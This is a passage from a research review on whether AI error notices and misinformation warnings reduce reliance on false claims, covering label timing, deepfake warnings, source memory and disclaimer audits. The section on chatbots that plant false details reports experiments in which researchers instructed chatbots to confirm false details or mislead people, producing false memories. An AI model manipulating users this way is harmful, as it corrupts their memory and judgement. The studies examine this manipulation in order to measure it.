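After a one-minute puzzle, people answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover the drug for menopause. Scores ranged from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more reliance on the claim.

| Version of the article | Reliance | Share of the claim's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
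| No false claim | 4.11 | – |
| Claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 0% |
| Claim, source discredited | 5.17 | 62% |
| Claim, corrected | 4.62 | 82% |
| Claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 | 98% |

The combination reduced reliance on the claim to the level of people who had never seen it, which is rare in this field. But readers took the test only minutes after the article. Every challenge, including the attack on the source, also told readers to disregard the claim, so the 62% probably overstates the effect of an attack alone.

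In their second experiment, with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues compared two kinds of attack on a claim's source: exposing a conflict of interest, and saying that the source had a history of false and misleading claims. The attack on the source's track record is closer to an AI error notice, because both concern how reliable a source is in general. When the source was a person, this attack removed about 70% of the claim's effect, compared with 56% for the conflict of interest. When the source was a media outlet, it removed 58%, compared with 63% for the conflict of interest. Ecker and colleagues had expected the track record to matter less for outlets, since some errors are normal when an outlet publishes so much work by so many writers. People may make a similar allowance for a chatbot that answers questions on many subjects.

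The attacks also lowered belief in claims that nobody had challenged. When people imagined the same person making new claims, their average belief was 5.86 out of 10 without an attack and 4.10 after hearing about the person's bad track record. This added doubt is sensible when someone habitually misleads, but it risks the tainted truth effect when a source is usually right.

### General warnings and labels on single headlines

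Social media companies have used both general warnings and labels on particular stories. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, recruiting 2,994 Americans online in May 2017. Everyone outside the control group rated nine political headlines, six false and three true, formatted as Facebook posts. Some people first saw a general warning modelled on Facebook's, with advice on spotting false news. For some, four of the six false headlines also carried a label, either "Disputed" or "Rated false", that named two fact-checking organisations.

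| Change in perceived accuracy (scale of 1 to 4) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, no labels | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" on the headline | −0.24 | – |
| "Rated false" on the headline | −0.34 | – |

Without a warning or label, people rated a false headline as at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. The "Disputed" label reduced this to 19% and the "Rated false" label to 16%. The labels worked about as well on headlines that suited people's politics as on other headlines. Neither label measurably reduced people's stated willingness to share the headlines.

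The general warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08, about a quarter of the effect of "Rated false", and in true headlines by 0.12. It clearly did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, and its effect looks like general scepticism. The difference between the two effects is too small to show that the warning lowered belief in true headlines more, and the false headlines already had low ratings, with less room to fall.

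The warning reduced belief in true headlines among people who saw no labels, but it had almost no effect on that belief (about +0.02) when some headlines carried a "Rated false" label. Perhaps the labels gave people something definite to be suspicious of. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated. The warning did not make the labels more effective.

*Quantifying the effects of fake news on behavior* (Greene and Murphy, 2021) measured intentions instead of belief. Its 3,746 participants read invented stories about COVID-19, and a story about problems with a contact-tracing app made people about 5% less willing to download it. A general warning about online misinformation made no detectable difference to how people responded to the stories, whether it stressed positive or negative consequences. The stories had small effects, so the warning had little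 to reduce. Still, the study was large, and its vague warning about a whole category of information is one of the closer parallels to an AI error notice.

The evidence for labels on single items is much stronger. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed it in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels generally reduce belief in false posts and sharing of them among supporters of different parties. In 2024, they analyzed 21 experiments with 14,133 people. On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

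Labels also seem to work outside experiments. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) examined posts on X, where users can write and vote on notes that correct a post. After a note appeared, reposts and likes were more than 40% lower than the researchers estimated they would have been without it. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only a little over 10%, because most sharing happens before the note appears. The researchers did not assign the notes at random, and people who stop sharing a post may still believe it.

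To use such labels, an AI company would first need to know which statements are wrong. Fact-checkers can examine a viral headline once and label it for everyone who sees it, but the AI's answer to the tenant may be seen by only that tenant.

### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling some false items can make the unlabelled ones more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this the *implied truth effect* and derive it from a simple model of how a rational reader would update a belief.

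Here is an example with invented numbers. A feed has 100 headlines, 50 true and 50 false. Fact-checkers examine a random fifth of them, make no errors and put a warning on the false ones they find:

- They label 10 false headlines, which leaves 90 without a label.
- Of those 90, 50 are true, so an unlabelled headline has a 56% chance of being true, up from 50%.
- A reader who thinks the fact-checkers examine four-fifths of all headlines will expect only 10 unlabelled false ones, and will put the chance at 50 out of 60, or 83%.

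The small rise to 56% is justified. The danger is that readers can easily overestimate how much the fact-checkers examine, because nobody sees the headlines they skipped. If the fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examine as "true", the effect disappears, because 40 true and 40 false headlines remain unlabelled and the chance that one of them is true returns to 50%.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the first prediction on 5,271 Americans, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw a "Disputed" label on six of the false headlines. They believed those six somewhat less than the control group did, and the unlabelled ones somewhat more. In a second study, with 1,568 people, "FALSE" labels made people less willing to share the labelled headlines and more willing to share the unlabelled ones. Adding "TRUE" labels to some true headlines removed, and even slightly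 reversed, the implied truth effect. Many of the people who saw only "FALSE" labels said they thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check, which supports the explanation.

The effect is small. Clayton and colleagues quote a figure of 0.03 from an earlier version of the paper. Their own estimates for unlabelled false headlines were 0.02 and 0.04, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect matters mainly because unlabelled false items can far outnumber labelled ones. If a label lowers belief in one false headline by 0.24 and raises belief in each unlabelled one by 0.03, the harm cancels the benefit when there are eight unlabelled false headlines for every labelled one. This ratio is a rough guide, since the effect should shrink when labels are rare.

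A notice under every AI answer can't have this effect, because no answer goes without one, but a chatbot that flagged only its doubtful statements could produce it. If the tenant saw flags on two sentences but not on the deadline, the deadline might seem more reliable than it would have with no flags.

### Labels before and after a headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested when a label should appear for its effect to last. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Depending on the group, a "true" or "false" label appeared just before each headline, alongside it or just after people rated it. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

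| When the label appeared | Misclassified headlines a week later, against no labels |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| Alongside the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

Labels shown after the headline therefore worked best, but much of their advantage over labels shown alongside it came from true headlines. Labels shown afterwards reduced belief in false headlines by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and labels shown alongside reduced it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels shown beforehand did not reduce belief in false headlines.

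Brashier and colleagues think that a late label works as feedback. Someone who rates a headline as accurate and then learns that it is false is surprised, and people remember surprising corrections well. Someone who sees "false" first has made no guess to correct, and may skip the headline without connecting it to the label. A week later, they find the headline familiar but have forgotten the label.

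This seems to contradict Higham and colleagues' conclusion that pre-warnings for witnesses are generally very effective, but the two kinds of experiment ask people to do different things. A pre-warned witness listens for conflicts with an event they saw, and noticing one can help them hold on to their own memory of it. The headline readers had no such memory. To do well a week later, they had to remember which of 36 headlines had which label or judge the headlines afresh, and a forgotten label could not help them do that, whenever it had appeared. The delay also differs, since many witness experiments test people on the same day, while Brashier's analysis covers only the ratings a week later. Labels shown first may have worked at the time and then lost their effect.

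Two other studies are consistent with these findings. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which followed people for two weeks, reports that warnings about fake news helped only briefly. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports that refuting misinformation afterward generally worked better than refuting it beforehand, although both reduced people's reliance on it.

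Late labels may not have the same advantage when people are scrolling normally. Brashier and colleagues had every participant rate each headline, and they point out that people who scroll without judging anything have weaker first impressions for a late label to correct. The tenant probably wouldn't rate the chatbot's answer either. More importantly, the labels correctly marked every headline as true or false. A notice that appears after every answer comes when feedback would, but the tenant can't learn from it whether that answer was right.

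### Videos that people know are fake

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video of somebody doing or saying something they never did. Deepfakes allow a strict test of specific warnings, because a viewer who accepts the warning has no reason to use anything in the video as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three such tests.

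In the first experiment, 75 people watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. They were first warned that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Another 100 people watched a version with noise over the confession and got no warning. Both groups rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the other group −0.40. Of the 52 warned people who agreed that the video was a deepfake, 28 still called Carter guilty because of what was in it.

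The second experiment, with 275 people, added a real video of an actor with the same script, and a general warning: "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos".

| Average rating (−3 to +3) | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter is guilty, fake video | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Carter is guilty, real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| The video is a deepfake, fake video | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
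| The video is a deepfake, real video | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.97 |

People who saw the noisy version averaged −0.29 for guilt. Against that baseline, the general warning removed about 58% of the fake confession's effect and the specific warning about 63%. This is a surprisingly good result for a warning that doesn't mention the video, and one of the few cases where a general warning has nearly matched a specific one. The general warning reduced the effect without making people any more likely to think the video was fake.

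The general warning also weakened the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. This drop was about half as large as the one for the fake confession. That could mean warned people judged the two videos a little better, but with groups of about 40, the difference could be chance. Clark and Lewandowsky read the result as general distrust and advise against general warnings about deepfakes. When the specific warning wrongly described the real video as fake, people gave the confession much less weight, so a false warning could help anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence.

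The specific warning had a larger advantage when people's explanations were taken into account. With no warning, 86.5% both called Carter guilty and cited the content of the fake video, compared with 62.5% with the general warning and 47.1% with the specific one.

The third experiment used a different fake video, in which a vegan influencer confesses that somebody saw her eating meat. After a specific warning, 56% of viewers believed the confession because of the video, compared with 87.5% of those who got no warning. Of the 30 warned viewers who thought the video was fake, half still relied on it.

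These results probably overstate how irrational people are. The group that "believed" the warning seems to include anyone who answered "maybe yes", and someone who is only fairly sure that a video is fake can reasonably give it some weight. The people and events were also fictional, so participants had little information besides the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could explain some of the video's influence. When they asked why people thought the video was fake, most answers mentioned flaws in the video, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. Viewers seem to have treated the warning as one clue and still judged the video for themselves.

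A separate two-country study, described by PsyPost, found that deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even though viewers considered them far less believable than genuine material.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, tested whether attacking the speaker's credibility would make a warning stronger, as Ecker and colleagues' results might suggest. Each of its two experiments had 1,250 participants. They read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman naming a local politician as the driver. Some first read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

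In both experiments, the warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings given by people who had seen no video. This evidence is firmer than that from the earlier experiments because each group had about 250 people.

Spearing and colleagues first tried to make the speaker less credible in one version by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, because earlier research had found that people trust foreign accents less. But British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and gave higher guilt ratings after it. They may have been better at hearing something artificial in the British accent because they knew it well.

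In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Both the unflattering introduction and the warning lowered guilt ratings, but the warning helped less when the woman already looked untrustworthy. Together, they removed only about half of the video's effect.

Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because a warning has less influence to remove once the witness has been discredited. Ecker and colleagues' two measures also overlapped, although together they were enough. The attack in the deepfake experiment may have had the wrong target. If the video is fake, the woman never accused anybody, so her fraud convictions have no bearing on whether the accusation is true. The person to distrust is whoever made the video, and Spearing and colleagues suggest testing an attack on that person next.

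Spearing and colleagues also suggest that the warning left a gap in the story, since participants had a crash, an injured victim and no other suspect. In the minibus experiment, telling participants about the hockey players filled a similar gap and reduced reliance on the false claim about as much as the detailed warning did. A replacement would be harder to supply here, because proving a video fake doesn't reveal who was driving. Participants also saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds, and the researchers expect the subtler labels on real platforms to be less effective.

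## What people remember about the source of AI answers

A warning about a source helps later only if people can still tell which claims came from that source. The tenant may read the chatbot's answer, with the notice below it, weeks before writing to the landlord. By then the notice is off the screen, and the tenant may remember "30 days" as a fact about renting without remembering that it came from the chatbot.

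### Labels that readers don't take in

Some readers cannot recall the source of a text minutes after reading it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) had 774 German adults read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, and a nutrition scientist had checked them. For 383 of the readers, the text had the note "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" directly below it. All participants rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend about it, and then said whether the text had named its author.

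Only 159 of the 383 (41.5%) remembered any mention of an author, and 135 (35%) could say the author was an AI. The answers don't show who overlooked the note and who read it but forgot. People with more education and nutrition knowledge remembered better.

Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message to the friend, only 17 (3%) mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had no note to pass on, but even if all 17 had seen the note, they would be only about 6% of those who saw it.

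The note also had little effect on trust. Average trust was 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The texts were accurate, so this trust was deserved.

The tenant has one advantage over these readers, because anyone who types a question into a chatbot knows where the answer came from, at least at the time.

### A week after working with a chatbot

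In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how long that knowledge lasts. They asked 184 people for 40 short ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. People had to copy half of the ideas from a chatbot and come up with the other half themselves. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot's help half of the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether the idea, and then the wording, was their own or came with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that a memory test was coming.

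| Who supplied the idea and the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The person supplied both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot's idea, person's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person's idea, chatbot's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| The chatbot supplied both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The lowest figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing. People who had put the chatbot's idea into their own words usually thought the idea was theirs. A tenant who copies the deadline into a letter to the landlord is doing something similar.

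Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixing human and AI work is especially bad for source memory. But a simple inference could explain some of the pattern. The test showed people the sentence but not the original idea, and somebody who recognises their own sentence will naturally assume the idea was theirs too. That assumption is right only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source, so it would produce more errors on mixed work.

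People kept some memory of which ideas were their own, whoever had written the sentence. When they had written it, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and up to 62% of the chatbot's, a gap of about 30 points. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% and up to 21%, a gap of about 43 points. The 37.7% therefore reflects a strong tendency to answer "mine" as well as poor memory.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates memory from guessing. They estimated that people truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When people had forgotten the source, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit sentences to the AI. The model fitted the data imperfectly, so these figures are rough averages.

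People had little sense of when they were wrong. For chatbot ideas they had put in their own words, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and less than one point higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The experiment had no group that took ideas from a friend or a website, so it can't show that people forget AI sources more easily than other sources. Earlier studies of human brainstorming also found people unknowingly claiming each other's ideas. With facts, people are likely to make a different mistake. Nobody is likely to believe that they invented a legal deadline, but the tenant could easily come to believe that they read it on a government website. A choice between "on my own" and "with AI support" would miss that error. In practice, the tenant could also look back at the chat, if it occurred to them.

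### Chatbots that plant false details

A worse mistake is to remember a chatbot's false detail as something you saw. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied this in an early experiment with GPT-4, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short break, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

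A third of these people answered on an online form and a third through a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest talked to a chatbot that also commented on their answers, and the researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. If somebody agreed that there was a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot praised their attention and added that the footage might show the vehicle. When one person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the person later reported having seen the tattoo.

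Everyone then took a memory test on the video, including a control group of 50 who had not answered the misleading questions. Almost all of them took the test again a week later.

| Group | False details reported, same day | False details reported, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

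These figures are shares of the five false details, not of the people. On the first day, people in the last group reported an average of 1.82 of the five.

The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the form, so the chat format itself seems to matter little. The group using the confirming chatbot did clearly worse than the other two. But a human interviewer could give the same false confirmation, and ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to. The result shows what can happen when a chatbot confirms a false detail, but not how often chatbots do this. Both chatbot groups knew they were talking to an AI, which evidently didn't protect them.

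The false memories lasted the week, but the control group's rate nearly doubled, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. Chan and colleagues suggest that people increasingly confused the video with their own imagination or later suggestions. The first memory test may have supplied some of those suggestions, because it asked everybody about things like the tattoo.

The results on confidence are weaker than they look, because much of the difference between the groups could reflect how many people had a false memory rather than how sure they were of it. On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence in false memories averaged 1.02 after the confirming chatbot and 0.475 in the control group. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.684. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 is possible only if people with no false memories counted as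 0.

Chan and colleagues did not ask people where they thought a detail came from. Some may have reported the tattoo because they trusted the police chatbot, without remembering seeing it. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by several of the same researchers, came closer to testing this. In it, 180 people read a news article. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. Afterwards, they all had to say which of 15 points, five of them false, had been in the original article.

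People who had talked to the misleading chatbot misremembered the most false points as being in the article. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, they also recognised the fewest true points and were less confident about them than people in the honest groups. The researchers report that the misleading summary increased false memories too, but Hedrih describes that increase as small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could clearly show only large differences. People took the test straight after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the confusion grows or fades.

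Pictures can have a similar effect. The MIT Media Lab reports that people who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections of the original images as a control group.

### When a discredited message recovers

Forgetting a source does the most harm when the source was the reason to doubt the message. One result is the sleeper effect, in which a message that people had reason to distrust persuades them more after a delay than it did at first, whereas persuasion normally fades.

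*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland and colleagues measured soldiers' opinions after an army propaganda film and found that the film had a larger effect after nine weeks than after five days. They first suggested that the soldiers had forgotten the untrustworthy source. But in later experiments people could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed in 1951 that people stop connecting the source with the message. By this account, the tenant could correctly say, if asked, that the deadline came from a chatbot, and still not think of the chatbot when using the deadline.

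Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues later proposed that the message and the reason for distrust both lose influence, but the reason for distrust loses it faster. Suppose a message would raise support for a policy by 10 points, and news that its author is a paid lobbyist would lower support by 10. At first the two effects cancel out. If a month later the message still adds 5 points and the news subtracts only 1, support has risen by 4 points without any new argument.

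The sleeper effect was so hard to find that reviewers in 1973 recommended giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis found that it does occur, but under fairly narrow conditions. People became more persuaded over time when the arguments and the reason for distrust had both been strong at first. The increase was larger among people able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for distrust came after the message. In 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, the effect appeared mostly with that order.

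*How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a second kind of sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible sources become more persuasive over time. This effect could matter for users who see chatbots as experts.

An AI error notice under an answer is in the position that risks a sleeper effect, and a tenant with a deposit at stake has good reason to think about the answer, which adds to the risk. But the tenant's belief can recover only if the notice lowered it in the first place, so the sleeper effect is a bigger threat to a strong warning than to a weak one.

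The finding about order seems to conflict with Brashier and colleagues' experiments, in which "true" and "false" labels had the most lasting effect when they came after the headline. The difference may be that those labels marked the claim itself as true or false. A remark about a source only gives people a reason to be less sure of the claim, and they can easily forget that reason.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* uses the sleeper effect to explain why a "disputed" tag on a news story might wear off, for instance when a friend later sends the same story without the tag. A bad reputation may not make a source easier to remember. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people remembered a trustworthy source better than an unspecified one, but an untrustworthy source had no reliable advantage.

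### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that combines an AI error notice with a delayed test of source memory. The closest study is *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023), which reports two experiments with 120 people in all. A social robot gave people some wrong words before a recognition test, and 77% of those words became false memories. The robot influenced people as much as another human did.

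The robot also warned people that it had reservations about the misinformation. A single warning did not reduce false memories. More frequent warnings about particular words made people more cautious overall but didn't protect them from those words. Higham and colleagues got a much better result by marking particular test questions in red. This may be because their students saw the red print while answering, whereas the robot's warnings came before the test, so people had to remember which words they covered. The robot experiments also tested whether people recognised words, not where they thought the words had come from.

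The effect of an error notice may wear off. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Buczel and colleagues in which pre-warnings worked in the short term but lost their effect after long delays, though the study did not concern chatbots.

To find out whether an error notice fails from the start or wears off, researchers could have people learn some facts from a chatbot and others from ordinary websites, with a few errors in both, and show the notice to half of them. Some people would take a test within minutes and the rest a week later. A notice that helped only the people tested within minutes would have worn off, while one that made no difference even to them would have failed from the start. The test would have to ask how far people believed each claim before asking where it came from, because the question about the source could remind them of a reason for doubt they would not otherwise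 have considered.

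## How AI error notices are worded, placed and repeated

ChatGPT's first users had to click "Next" to get past a warning. OpenAI told them on one of the start-up screens that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and was not intended to give advice (*Appendix 2*, a set of early ChatGPT disclaimers).

By May 2023, every page of ChatGPT had the notice "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" (Willison, 2023). The list hardly narrows the warning, since nearly everything a chatbot can get wrong is a fact of some kind. Willison called the notice clearly inadequate, partly because ChatGPT would also invent new details to support an error. The later wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", drops the list and adds an instruction.

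People seem to prefer being told to verify an AI's results to being warned that it can make mistakes. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, US adults highlighted the words in sample notices that they liked or found helpful, and the words they didn't. "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "Verify the results", which came straight after it in the same notice, got 4. This doesn't show that the instruction works, because people can like advice without following it. Some respondents also wanted to know how to check an answer and which kinds of answer are more reliable, which no short notice explains.

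The exact wording of these notices is hard to document. OpenAI and Anthropic both have help pages about wrong answers, but neither page quotes the line that users see in the chat. Public documentation of the current lines in Gemini and Copilot is no better. Companies can also reword their notices at any time, so OpenAI may have changed the familiar ChatGPT line above by late 2026.

The help pages are more specific than the notice. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, including wrong dates and invented citations, and tells users always to verify quotes, data and technical information. It also warns that the model can express high confidence in a wrong answer. Elsewhere, OpenAI advises people to consult a qualified expert before making important health, legal or financial decisions. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* tells users to scrutinise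 high-stakes advice and look at the web pages Claude cites. The tenant would find all of this useful, but would have to go looking for it.

Microsoft's bluntest warning is in Copilot's terms of use. The terms, apparently last updated in October 2025, describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*.

| Where the user finds it | Product | Wording |
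|---|---|---|
| Near the answers | ChatGPT | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." |
| Help page | ChatGPT | "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source" |
| Help page | Claude | Users "should not rely on Claude as a singular source of truth" |
| Terms of use | Copilot | "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" |

In these examples, the warnings get stronger as they get further from the answer.

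The notice near the answers generally stays the same whatever the topic. Uxcel's *Designing effective alert patterns*, a course for designers, describes this as standard practice for chatbots and image generators. It adds that tools for summarising text, drafting emails or correcting grammar rarely have a notice, although they make mistakes too. Users also can't count on the answer itself to show when it may be wrong. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude can state wrong information confidently without any sign that something needs checking, and that turning on web search doesn't reliably fix this.

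### Google's notice on health answers

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have had a longer notice for health questions. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a Guardian investigation, describes how a user would reach it:

1. The user searches for a health question and gets a summary, with no notice.
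2. The user clicks "Show more" and gets further medical advice.
3. At the very end of that advice, in smaller and lighter type, the user finds the notice.

People who read only the first summary don't see the notice. It describes the answer as "for informational purposes only", recommends consulting a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and ends with "AI responses may include mistakes".

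Google did not deny any of this, but a spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice, because the summaries often do so in their own text "when appropriate". That is a reasonable point about visibility, since people are more likely to read a sentence in the summary than small print after a click. But advice to see a doctor doesn't warn people that the summary may be wrong. Someone who thinks a blood test result is fine because the summary gave the wrong normal range has no reason to see a doctor.

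The example resembles a real case. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google removed its summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests in January 2026, after the Guardian had found some of the company's health summaries misleading. Summaries for other medical searches remained.

Tom Bishop, who runs patient information at the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, told the Guardian that the notice should come first, in type as large as the rest. That would certainly help people see it, but the one small experiment on placement, reported in *The Transparency Trap*, can't show whether they would then trust the answer less. Fifty-two people rated short advisory texts and said how much the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.40 for bold type at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.23 for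 ordinary type at the end, and the differences were not significant. People who had seen no disclaimer gave its influence an average of 3.12, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

### Disclaimers inside the answers

Chatbots can also put warnings in the answers themselves, as when a model writes that it is an AI and not a doctor. The main audit of these warnings is by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. In early 2025, they asked 17 language models 500 common medical questions, three times each, about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results.

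| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that the disclaimer rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year. They fitted that trend to just the four averages in the table, and the first comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the average counts all nine models equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by 2024.

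The results for medical images are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of outputs with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reportedly gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Even if the other three models had given none, the 2025 average would be about 10%. The decline is probably real, but the 1.05% figure looks wrong.

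The audit counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count. If a model stopped writing "I am not a doctor" and started recommending a doctor at the right moments, the audit would record a decline in safety messaging, though patients might be better off.

Unlike the line on the screen, these disclaimers varied with the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. GPT-4 Turbo gave them for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of the most suspicious ones. Their frequency therefore rose with risk to some extent, but not consistently. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5%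 of answers about medicines, where a mistake could easily be dangerous.

More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers on images (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues see this as a safety concern, because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case. Their study included no patients, so it can't show whether patients would act on these disclaimers.

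The researchers also accessed the models through programming interfaces rather than the chat apps that patients use. The apps may give different answers, and they add their own notices. The models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit on 2026 models.

### The thousandth time

Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day has the notice on screen for 3,650 answers a year. People respond less and less to something that recurs without consequence, which psychologists call habituation.

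The best evidence on repeated warnings comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they looked at security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined, but recovered at least partly from one day to the next. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones also heeded permission warnings less and less. Again, the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings varied in appearance.

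People may ignore a familiar warning because they have stopped taking it in, or because they have learned that it rarely matters. The scans and eye tracking suggest that the first explanation is at least partly right, because changing how the warning looked restored attention to it without adding information. Both explanations could apply to an AI error notice, since it looks the same every time and most of the answers above it are right.

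The comparison isn't exact, because a security warning usually interrupts people and makes them click something, while an AI error notice never interrupts them. People may tune out the notice faster, or they may have hardly looked at it in the first place, in which case their attention couldn't drop much further.

*The Transparency Trap* attributes its results partly to "banner blindness", the habit of skipping anything that looks like a banner. Its AI texts had an average influence rating of 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. But the study didn't track participants' eye movements, and the rating question had the problem already described, so banner blindness is only a guess here.

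Memory is a rougher measure of attention. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, 97.8% of people who saw an AI label before the chat said afterwards that they remembered it. Even if people who overlooked the label said "yes" as often as the group that never saw one, about 97% had noticed it. Fewer than half of König and colleagues' readers remembered the note directly below their text. The two studies differ in other ways, but a label shown before people start is probably much harder to miss than a line under something they have already read, which is closer to how AI error notices usually appear.

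Eye tracking would be better evidence than either. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) used it in a laboratory with people reading news articles written with AI help. Fixations (the pauses in which the eye takes in text) were longer when there was a one-line disclosure. So people look at a short disclosure when it is new to them. But that disclosure was about AI use, not errors, and the readers had not already seen it many times. No published study seems to have tracked where people look when an ordinary error notice appears under a chatbot's answer, or how this changes over months.

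### What the law requires

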